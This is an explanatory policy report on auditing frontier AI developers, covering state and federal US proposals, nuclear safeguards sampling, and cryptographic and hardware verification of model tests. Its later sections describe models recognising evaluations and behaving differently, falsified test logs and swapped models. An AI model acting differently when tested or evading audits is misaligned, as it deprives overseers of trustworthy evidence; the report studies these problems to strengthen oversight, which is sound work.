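The argument against the first exemption is that developers qualify for it with the kind of evidence that outside tests are supposed to check. The exemption makes a low score on a dangerous-ability benchmark even more useful to them, because it saves them the cost and delay of an outside evaluation. A developer with a truly similar model and one that tested carelessly could submit much the same report, so the claim of similarity deserves little credit until someone checks it.

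But checking the narrow claim that B scores no higher than A on particular benchmarks need not take 20 days. The AI Office or A's original evaluators could rerun those benchmarks on both models with the same setup. They could do this for a random sample of exempt models and add tests that the developer didn't know about in advance. The Commission could use its existing powers to ask for this evidence, but the Code doesn't require anyone to rerun the tests before an exempt model goes on sale.

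## Audit requirements for AI in the United States

Only one compulsory AI audit requirement in the United States has been in force long enough to judge. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use software to screen job candidates to get an outside audit of that software for bias. Newer laws and bills cover the companies that build the most capable models. Illinois will require those companies to hire auditors from 2028, and members of Congress have proposed several plans that go further.

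### New York City's hiring law

The city's Local Law 144 requires an employer to have an independent auditor check its hiring software every year, post the results publicly and tell candidates about the software, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which auditors calculate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

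impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for these audits. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

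These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only software that plays a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges whether its own software does. An employer with no posted audit might use no such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover what it uses, or might be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues named "null compliance".

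Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring software treats groups similarly, or that employers with bad results didn't post them. Suppose 100 employers have their software audited and half of them get a ratio below 0.8. If everyone with a good result posts it and only one in ten of the others does, the public sees 55 audits, 50 of them good. Even if all 55 are accurate, they would make good results seem much more common than they are.

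The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one.

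The department had the most trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Job applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. The city has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

A regulator of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, would find a missing audit much more easily, because only a few well-known companies build such models. But these regulators will also have to check claims that a rule doesn't apply, which hardly anyone was doing in New York. One example is a European developer's claim that its new model is similarly safe to an old one.

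### From published promises to audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both rely on disclosure. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must follow it. Earlier versions of both bills also required audits. California legislators removed a clause requiring outside audits from 2030, and the final RAISE Act has no audit clause. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that the evidence under both laws comes from the developers' own documents and reports.

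Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three states' laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit, which works as follows:

- **Who needs one:** frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).
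- **Who does it:** an independent third party that the developer itself retains.
- **What it covers:** whether the developer has complied, checked once a year.
- **What surrounds it:** requirements on access, and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).
- **Penalties:** up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

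The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this delay gives developers time to build their compliance programmes. It also means nobody will know before 2028 whether the audits find anything.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer could save $50 million by skipping a safeguard that its framework promises, while risking only a $1 million fine. In the audit model from the first chapter, skipping it is profitable unless the chance of detection is at least 50/51, or about 98%. A developer also has other things to lose. One that is about to sell shares to the public might fear a published finding far more than the fine, so the rules on publication could do more than the penalties to keep developers honest.

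### Keeping a promise and making a good one

An auditor who certifies that a company follows its own framework hasn't judged whether the framework is any good. A developer might promise to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and to hold back any model its managers consider unacceptably risky. If the company runs a short test and the managers consider the result and approve the model, an honest auditor can check the dates and minutes and certify full compliance, even when the test was far too easy to reveal a dangerous model.

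METR's third review of Anthropic shows the same difference in a real case. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about automated research, and might have noticed that the answer to the key question was missing. METR's more serious objection, that even a perfect survey couldn't support Anthropic's conclusion, was a judgement about adequacy.

A compliance audit can also reward vague promises. An auditor will find it harder to fail a company that commits to "appropriate" testing than one that commits to 2,000 test questions and a fixed pass mark, so annual audits give every developer a reason to make its next framework looser. Publishing the framework partly offsets this incentive, because critics can compare companies' promises. Illinois also requires the framework to address a list of subjects, including cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks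 from models that a company uses only internally, but a developer can address a subject without doing much about it.

The argument for auditing compliance first is that auditors can do it well. Two competent auditors with the same records should usually agree on whether a company ran the tests it promised. Experts disagree about how much testing is enough, and no technical standard settles the question. A compliance certificate therefore deserves fairly high credit as evidence that the company did what it promised, but very little as evidence that its model is safe.

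### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

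1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

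The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it includes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It does suggest that Congress or regulators might one day turn the measures into law.

The companies agreed on some deadlines at a meeting with the administration on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

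The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and no date has been announced for the auditor to complete any work. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a small firm on December 31 to read some documents, or by giving a team of specialists six months of access to its systems. If the board committee meets by the end of January, an auditor hired on the last permitted day will have had a month to work, and the standards for the controls may be only days old. The committee will probably base its first review mostly on what the company's own staff tell it.

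The accord doesn't specify what an auditor must test, what qualifications it needs or who may do the work. The choice of auditor could become political. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed to review AI models because of their ideological leanings. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. Eastland also reports that Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A company could therefore please the White House by choosing an auditor without such ties, and the accord doesn't require the company to show that this auditor knows how to test a frontier model.

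Still, with the accord, all six companies have publicly accepted that management shouldn't be the only judge of its own controls. Once each has hired an auditor, it will be harder for any of them to argue that outside audits are unworkable.

### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require both developers' own checks and independent verification. It grew out of a discussion draft they published in June. That draft required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage,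 through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model's own harmful actions.

The July bill made the compliance audit annual and added a second tier. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the first tier, in which a large developer must publish a framework that meets certain minimum requirements, follow it and undergo an independent audit of whether it did. In the second tier, a government-licensed private body, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO), continually assesses the framework itself. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that the IVO would judge whether the framework would be adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it properly.

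| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company follow its framework? | Is the framework good enough? |
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
| Size in the July bill | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion of spending |
| Who checks | An independent third-party auditor | A licensed IVO |

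The sizes come from PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the July bill, and apply to a company's previous 36 months. Both tiers cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, counts later fine-tuning towards this total, so a developer couldn't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

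Trahan has since rewritten the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July version would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas that included third-party audits, and that Trahan's office said it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. On November 19 she published a summary of a new version, in which federal law would only set a minimum. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), published ten days later, reports that state laws that protect people more would survive and that she had not yet released the full text. The Illinois audits could therefore continue alongside the federal ones.

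The new version would also require developers to report more safety incidents, and would subject them to disclosure rules and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors with little human work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes these details to Politico. Outsiders studying recursive self-improvement currently depend on what companies agree to reveal, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about its own acceleration.

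The rewrite kept the IVOs, but Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, has so far not formally joined the new version. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

### Who should examine the largest developers

The rival plans differ most on how much government should be involved. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would have let evaluators work without a licence and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

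At the other extreme, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it above the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which both leave the testing to IVOs. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

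| Plan | Who examines the developer | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | An auditor that the developer retains | Impose civil penalties |
| White House accord | An auditor that the developer hires | Nothing under the accord itself |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | Block a model after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court |
| FRONTIER Act | An auditor, plus a licensed IVO for the largest developers | Block a dangerous model |
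| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Refuse to approve a release |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | Generally make release depend on the agency's recommendations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Set safety standards, block a release and limit the pace of development |

Letting evaluators work without licences has some advantages. Few people can do this work, and a licensing office could take years to approve them or could reject groups whose opinions it dislikes. Officials who regard outside assessments as pseudoscience might not judge applicants fairly. But without licences, a developer that dislikes one evaluator's methods can look for a less demanding evaluator or encourage someone to set one up.

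Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business, and they can have clearance to see classified information about weapons and hacking. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act with a Republican, argues that outside testers lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. The government is short of capacity too. His bill gives the reviewing agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and lets the developer release the model if the agency doesn't finish in time. An overworked agency could therefore let models through without making a decision about them.

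Most of the draft SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, though its emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem, given how fast models improve. Relying on one government body would also repeat the weakness of the American car tests, in which everyone missed whatever the single tester missed. The Act would work better if private evaluators kept testing the same models by other methods.

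### State experiments with IVOs

States considered licensing private verifiers before Congress did. California's SB 813, a failed bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. In an early version, certification gave a developer a defence if someone sued it for injury or damage that the system caused. This gave a private certificate a great deal of credit, since an injured person could have lost their case because one verifier was lenient.

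Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme instead, which can show what verification costs and how long it takes. To find out whether the verifiers' conclusions are right, somebody would also have to repeat part of their work, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

### Who pays the verifier

The main objection to IVOs is that developers would choose and pay them. An opinion piece in Accounting Today accepts that licensed verifiers would be a real improvement over nothing, but argues from the history of accounting that who pays an examiner affects what it is willing to find. The article proposes having all the companies pay into a common pool, limiting people's moves between the examiner and the companies, and preventing anyone who wants a favourable result from removing the examiner. The common pool resembles the one in Gujarat, though that was only one part of the package tested there.

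Supporters of IVOs reply that licensing would keep verifiers rigorous. Fathom (2026), Andrew Freedman's organisation, says the bill holds companies and verifiers to one public standard, the adequate reduction of catastrophic risk. Verifiers would compete to find better methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work didn't hold up in practice, so a verifier that passed one client too easily would risk its whole business. Supporters also argue that writing the test methods into law would be worse, because advances in the technology would soon make them outdated.

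This reply is strongest where bad verification soon leads to visible failures, but catastrophes are expected to be rare even when safety work is poor. Suppose a lenient IVO has five clients, each with a serious flaw that the IVO should have caught, and each flaw has a 2% chance per year of causing an incident that the public notices. The IVO would have about a 36% chance (0.98 to the fiftieth power) of going ten years without such an incident. Until one happened, clients would see a verifier that was quick, cheap and pleasant to deal with.

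Competition may also make IVOs more lenient, because the developer is the customer and may just want to pass. This happened to the credit rating agencies, which competed hard before 2008. Licensing rules could counter this by letting someone other than the developer assign the IVO, as the EU now does when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model.

### Letting insurers do the checking

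Another approach would have insurers assess developers, since an insurer loses money if its assessment is wrong. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for making developers pay for more of the harm their systems cause and requiring them to carry insurance for it. An insurer would have to examine a developer before setting a price, and could refuse to cover a careless one.

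Suppose the law requires $10 billion of insurance and a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss that large. Ignoring costs and profit, the fair premium is $100 million a year. An insurer that accepts the developer's assurances and puts the chance at 0.2% will charge $20 million and lose $80 million a year on average. An auditor that made the same mistake would keep its fee. Real safety work would also lower the developer's premium straight away, a benefit none of the audit plans offers.

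But insurance has the same trouble with rare events. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges too little to cover it has about a 90% chance of paying nothing for ten years. By then, its managers could have collected their bonuses and left. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for AI catastrophes. The insurer also cares only about losses up to the policy limit, so if an accident could cause $1 trillion of damage, an insurer with a $10 billion policy has no reason to worry about the other $990 billion.

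Weil would address the last problem by letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Developers and their insurers would then pay for the risk of a larger accident before one happened. This works only if smaller accidents happen first and courts can estimate how bad they might have been.

Supporters of IVOs can fairly say that a verifier examines the safeguards directly and doesn't need a history of claims. An insurer could also combine the two approaches by making cover conditional on an IVO's approval. It would then want a strict IVO, because it would pay for a lenient one's mistakes. The SAFE AI Act would help create this market by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

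### What happens after a bad finding

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, worries less about how evaluators get their results than about what happens afterwards. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In Gujarat, plants cut pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the audit. A paper that Bogen co-wrote also warns that the industry could capture the system and use it to keep out smaller competitors, and that audits for catastrophic risk may overlook harm to people's civil rights.

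Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could license the verifiers but could intervene against a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Even Fathom, which praised the bill, wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. This is a serious gap in a system that depends on auditors the developer pays. MORSECORP's own head of security, for example, brought the case over the company's false score.

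A regulator could make any of these plans more reliable by repeating a sample of the private verifiers' work. The Commerce Department's testing centre is the obvious candidate to do this. It now has $10 million a year for all its work. The June draft would have given it $300 million over three years, ten times its current annual rate.

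## Digital evidence compared with physical inspection

A regulator that re-checks a sample of an AI developer's tests has to decide how many to check and know that nobody altered or removed any beforehand. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with both problems for decades, but they can count and weigh nuclear material, while an AI regulator mostly sees files that the developer created.

### How a state accounts for its nuclear material

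The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It applied these checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Under the most complete kind of agreement, a state must declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and inspectors use this self-report as their list of things to check.

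Each plant keeps accounts rather like a shop's stock records. At the end of each period its staff measure what is there and compare it with what should be there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

For separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference between recorded and measured amounts should be zero. A plant that handles powders or liquids will usually show a small difference, because no measurement is exact. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects this uncertainty to have a standard deviation of about 1%. In a plant with 800 kg of plutonium to account for, that is 8 kg, the amount the agency treats as possibly enough for a bomb. A theft could therefore go undetected even when the material is weighed.

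The agency calls this amount a "significant quantity". It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

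These figures tell inspectors how much they can't afford to miss and how quickly they need to notice a loss.

Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They then seal what they have checked and install cameras, so they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. A seal is useful only if there is no other way into the container, so they examine the container too.

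A state might falsify its records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors can counter borrowing by visiting several plants at the same time. The state might also leave a whole site out of its declaration. In the 1990s, after undeclared material turned up at undeclared sites in some countries, the agency began looking for omissions from declarations as well as checking their contents. Its inspectors now wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and analyse the dust, because nuclear work leaves particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

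### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything. Suppose they check a quarter of the items, chosen at random. Each false item then has about a three-quarters chance of escaping, and the chance that ten false items all escape is about 0.75 to the tenth power, or 6%. The IAEA's rule works backwards from the chance of failure that inspectors will accept:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

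N is the number of items on the list, d is the number of false ones, b is the accepted chance of missing them all, and n is the number to check. The table shows n for a list of 1,000 records when b is 5%.

| False records | Result of the formula | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 950 |
| 10 | 258.9 | 259 |
| 50 | 58.2 | 59 |

The number of records inspectors need to check depends much more on the share that are false than on the length of the list. If 100 of 10,000 records were false, which is still 1%, inspectors would need to check only 296.

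Inspectors don't know how many items a state has falsified, but they can use the significant quantity to work out how many it would need to falsify. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. The state would have to empty four cans to get the significant quantity of 8 kg, so d is 4, and inspectors who accept a 10% chance of missing the diversion must check 88 cans. The state could instead take half a kilogram from each of 16 cans. Inspectors would then need to check only 27, but they would need instruments precise enough to detect that a quarter of a can's contents was missing.

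### The same rule applied to test logs

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 1,000 attempts at a hacking test, but the developer falsified ten of the logs. A regulator that reran 259 randomly chosen attempts would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false log. If the developer had falsified 50 logs, 59 reruns would give about the same chance.

The regulator has no equivalent of the significant quantity for deciding how many false logs matter. If one successful attack would change its view of the model, d is 1 and it must check 950 of the 1,000 logs for a 95% chance of finding the false one. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a developer that falsified many results to change an average score, but it is likely to miss a single log that somebody rewrote to hide an alarming result unless the regulator checks nearly all of them.

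The rule also depends on three assumptions:

- **The list is complete.** If the developer made 1,010 attempts and left out the ten that succeeded, the regulator could check all 1,000 logs and find nothing.
- **Nothing changes between the declaration and the check.** If the developer learns which logs the regulator has chosen and can correct them first, the regulator will find nothing either.
- **The inspector recognises a false item on seeing it.** If a rerun exposes a false log only half the time, the chance of missing all ten rises from 5% to about 25%.

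The last assumption is a particular problem for AI, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

### What files lack, and what they offer

An inspector can detect that plutonium has been stolen from a can by weighing it. But copying a model leaves the original intact, and if someone deletes a log, the regulator can't work out from the remaining files how many there used to be. An employee with the right permissions can also rewrite a log and its date, and the new file may look just like an original.

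The model that passed a test may not be the one that customers use. OpenAI, for example, got its FrontierMath score with an earlier version of o3 than the one it sold. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Plutonium also weighs the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but AI models can often recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

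Digital evidence also has advantages. Analysing a plutonium sample uses up part of it, but ten teams can run the same test on the same AI model without using it up. With enough care, they can get identical results. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies on checking AI services, scored saved replies one at a time with software that always does its arithmetic in the same way, and repeated runs matched to the last bit. Exact copies can also help the regulator, since a developer can't rewrite a log undetected if someone else holds a copy of the original.

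### Hashes and tamper-evident logs

An outsider can check that a log hasn't changed without holding the whole log. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A developer can therefore send a regulator the hash of a confidential log today and show the log next month. If the log's hash matches the one sent earlier, the log hasn't changed since then.

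This is called a commitment. Hashing alone doesn't hide contents that are easy to guess. If a developer commits to a whole-number test score between 0 and 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the score before hashing.

Pardasani and Singh (2026) used cryptographic commitments to stop AI judges from favouring particular models in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*. Each judge posts a salted hash of its score before it learns which model wrote the answer, then reveals the score and the salt. This can show that the judge didn't change its score afterwards, but not that the score was fair or that the judge hadn't guessed which model wrote the answer from its style. Their pilot had only 58 questions.

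A tamper-evident log applies the same idea to a series of records. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. An outsider has to hold the latest hash, though, or the developer could rebuild the whole chain.

Nuclear inspectors use a similar method at some fuel factories. The operator sends its operating data to an electronic "mailbox" in almost real time, and inspectors may arrive at short notice on a random day. The operator therefore has to decide what to declare before it knows whether inspectors are coming.

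Hashing is very fast. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a record of all the internal calculations behind a model's answer took 5.8 milliseconds. But a hash doesn't show whether a log entry is true, and a test that was never logged has no hash. The regulator could reduce the problem of missing tests by making developers register each test before it starts, when nobody knows the result. If a developer then removed a bad result, the log would still show a registered test with no result.

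### Attestation in secure hardware

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that the test recorded in it took place. Some processors can help with this because they contain a protected area with encrypted memory, which even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor hashes the software that loads there and signs the result with a secret key from the manufacturer. Anyone with the matching public key can check this signed statement, called an attestation.

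Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used such hardware to run safety benchmarks for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. Both check the attestation, to make sure that they are dealing with a protected area running the agreed software.
2. The developer sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in its encrypted test. Neither can see the other's.
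3. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score.
4. The statement goes into a public log.
5. Customers can later receive a signed statement with each reply, showing that it came from the model with that hash.

The last step deals directly with swapped models, but the prototype was slow and expensive. This was mainly because its secure hardware had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version with secure GPUs could cost as little as five times the ordinary price.

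Memory limits also required compressing the model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% with a somewhat different setup. An attestation for the compressed model would have been genuine, but it could have misled a reader who took it as a measurement of the full model.

The signing takes little time. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for a complete attestation of a machine with a recent NVIDIA GPU, excluding network delay. Scale is a bigger obstacle, because training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs working together. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the secure mode on current GPUs doesn't yet extend across several of them, although NVIDIA has suggested that its next generation will allow this.

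Everyone must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such protected areas. The parties could run the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers could choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one of those systems would then expose the developer's model.

### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It lets a developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers used in it. For an AI model, these numbers are the weights, which the model learned in training and which a competitor would most like to steal.

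In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a proof of this kind for auditing models. The auditor first decides what to measure and what result would be acceptable. The developer then commits to its weights. The auditor chooses the test material only after that, so the developer can't train the model on it. Finally, the developer runs the model and sends the score, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

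The auditor can check the proof in under half a second, but Liang and colleagues estimate that producing it takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. They added up timings for separate parts of the calculation, using artificial data, rather than measuring one complete audit. Committing to the weights takes roughly another half an hour, but the developer does this only once for each model.

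Even at that speed, a test in which the model read and wrote a million tokens, as an AI agent might during a long task, would take about three days to prove. It would probably take longer, because the most computationally demanding part of the proof grows faster than the text. Frontier models also have far more than 13 billion weights. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described such proofs as requiring too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of weights, and component timings for a smaller model don't overturn that judgement.

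Methods that need less computation give up some certainty. An earlier system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one answer from a model with 7 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI* instead commits to the whole calculation and reveals only the values along one path through the model. Its proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, but the checker can verify it in about 12 milliseconds. Like other sampling methods, this method could miss a small change elsewhere in the calculation.

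Even a perfect proof covers only the question the auditor asked. Liang and colleagues warn against treating theirs as a guarantee that a model is safe or fit for a particular use. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model or whether customers receive the same one. It also depends on the discrete logarithm problem remaining too hard to solve.

### Detecting a swapped model

Customers who pay for one model may receive another. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models provided a model that differed from the version Meta published. The audit couldn't establish why, but a service might compress a model to save money or replace it with an older one.

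An outsider can't tell whether a service is running the advertised model just by comparing their answers to the same question, because one model often gives different answers and honest services use different settings. *API-TAIL* instead measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Different settings tend to make all the replies somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for any shift in the whole batch. It then counts the replies that still look very unusual. If there are too many, another model probably wrote some of them.

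In the main experiments, the dishonest service sent 10% of requests to a substitute. With 200 requests, the method caught this at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. Among 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, so an alarm is a better reason for a second audit than for a penalty.

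The method failed badly in one case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. With each service's default settings and longer replies allowed, the method never caught this substitute at the 10% rate, even with 400 requests. With fixed settings and short replies, it caught the same substitute 42% of the time with 200 requests and 71% with 400. A closely related model can write replies that the newer one might easily have written. A regulator might worry most about this kind of swap if the newer version had extra safety training.

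The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights. Anyone can run the method on a model with public weights, but for a closed model the developer would have to run the method itself or let the auditor use the weights under supervision.

### Models that recognise tests

None of these methods helps much if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. The hash, the attestation and the proof would all be genuine, but the result could still be as misleading as the low emissions readings from Volkswagen's cars in laboratory tests.

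*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked questions to test whether they could tell the two apart. A model that was guessing would rank a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation half the time. These models did so between 76% and 89% of the time. In each family of closed models, the newest was the best at it.

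That measures ability. It doesn't show that a model wonders about tests without being asked, or that it acts on its suspicions, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. But models don't always write down what they notice. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. This was sensible, since a good result would have deserved little credit.

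Access to a model's internal workings may help. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who see only a model's answers can easily miss problems. Auditors with fuller access can study the calculations behind an answer, or train the model further to bring out an ability it doesn't normally show. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but they knew what they had trained the model to do. An auditor would have to find out whether a model had picked up such a habit by accident, and whether the adjustment had removed it.

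### Counting chips instead of files

The largest AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed using these chips to verify that developers follow rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep records of how they trained each model. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show that each one came from a declared training run. Governments would also track chip sales to give inspectors a complete list to sample from.

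The sampling rule suits this plan well. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a secret training run. If each of those 1,000 chips saved a fingerprint, inspectors would need to examine only 30 chips, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fingerprint.

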